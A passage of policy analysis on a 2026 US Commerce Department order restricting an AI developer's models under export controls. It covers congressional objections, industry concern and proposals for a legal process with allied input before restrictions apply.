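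Within a week, lawmakers questioned the order in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They told him that he seemed to have made "a significant new application" of export controls, with consequences for the whole American AI industry. Unlike a subpoena, a letter can't compel an answer. But the Americans who complained about the order had representatives who could write to Lutnick, hold up his budget or change the law he relied on, while British and Japanese users could complain only to governments that had been cut off too.

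Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order had made developers and their customers worry about further government intervention. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Congress could write a law that requires published reasons and a deadline for review, and gives allied governments a chance to comment before a restriction applies to their citizens.

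The November rule offers a small version of this. Allied governments, companies and members of parliament can all comment on it until 19 January 2027. By then the rule will have been in force for two months, and the Commerce Department makes the final decision.
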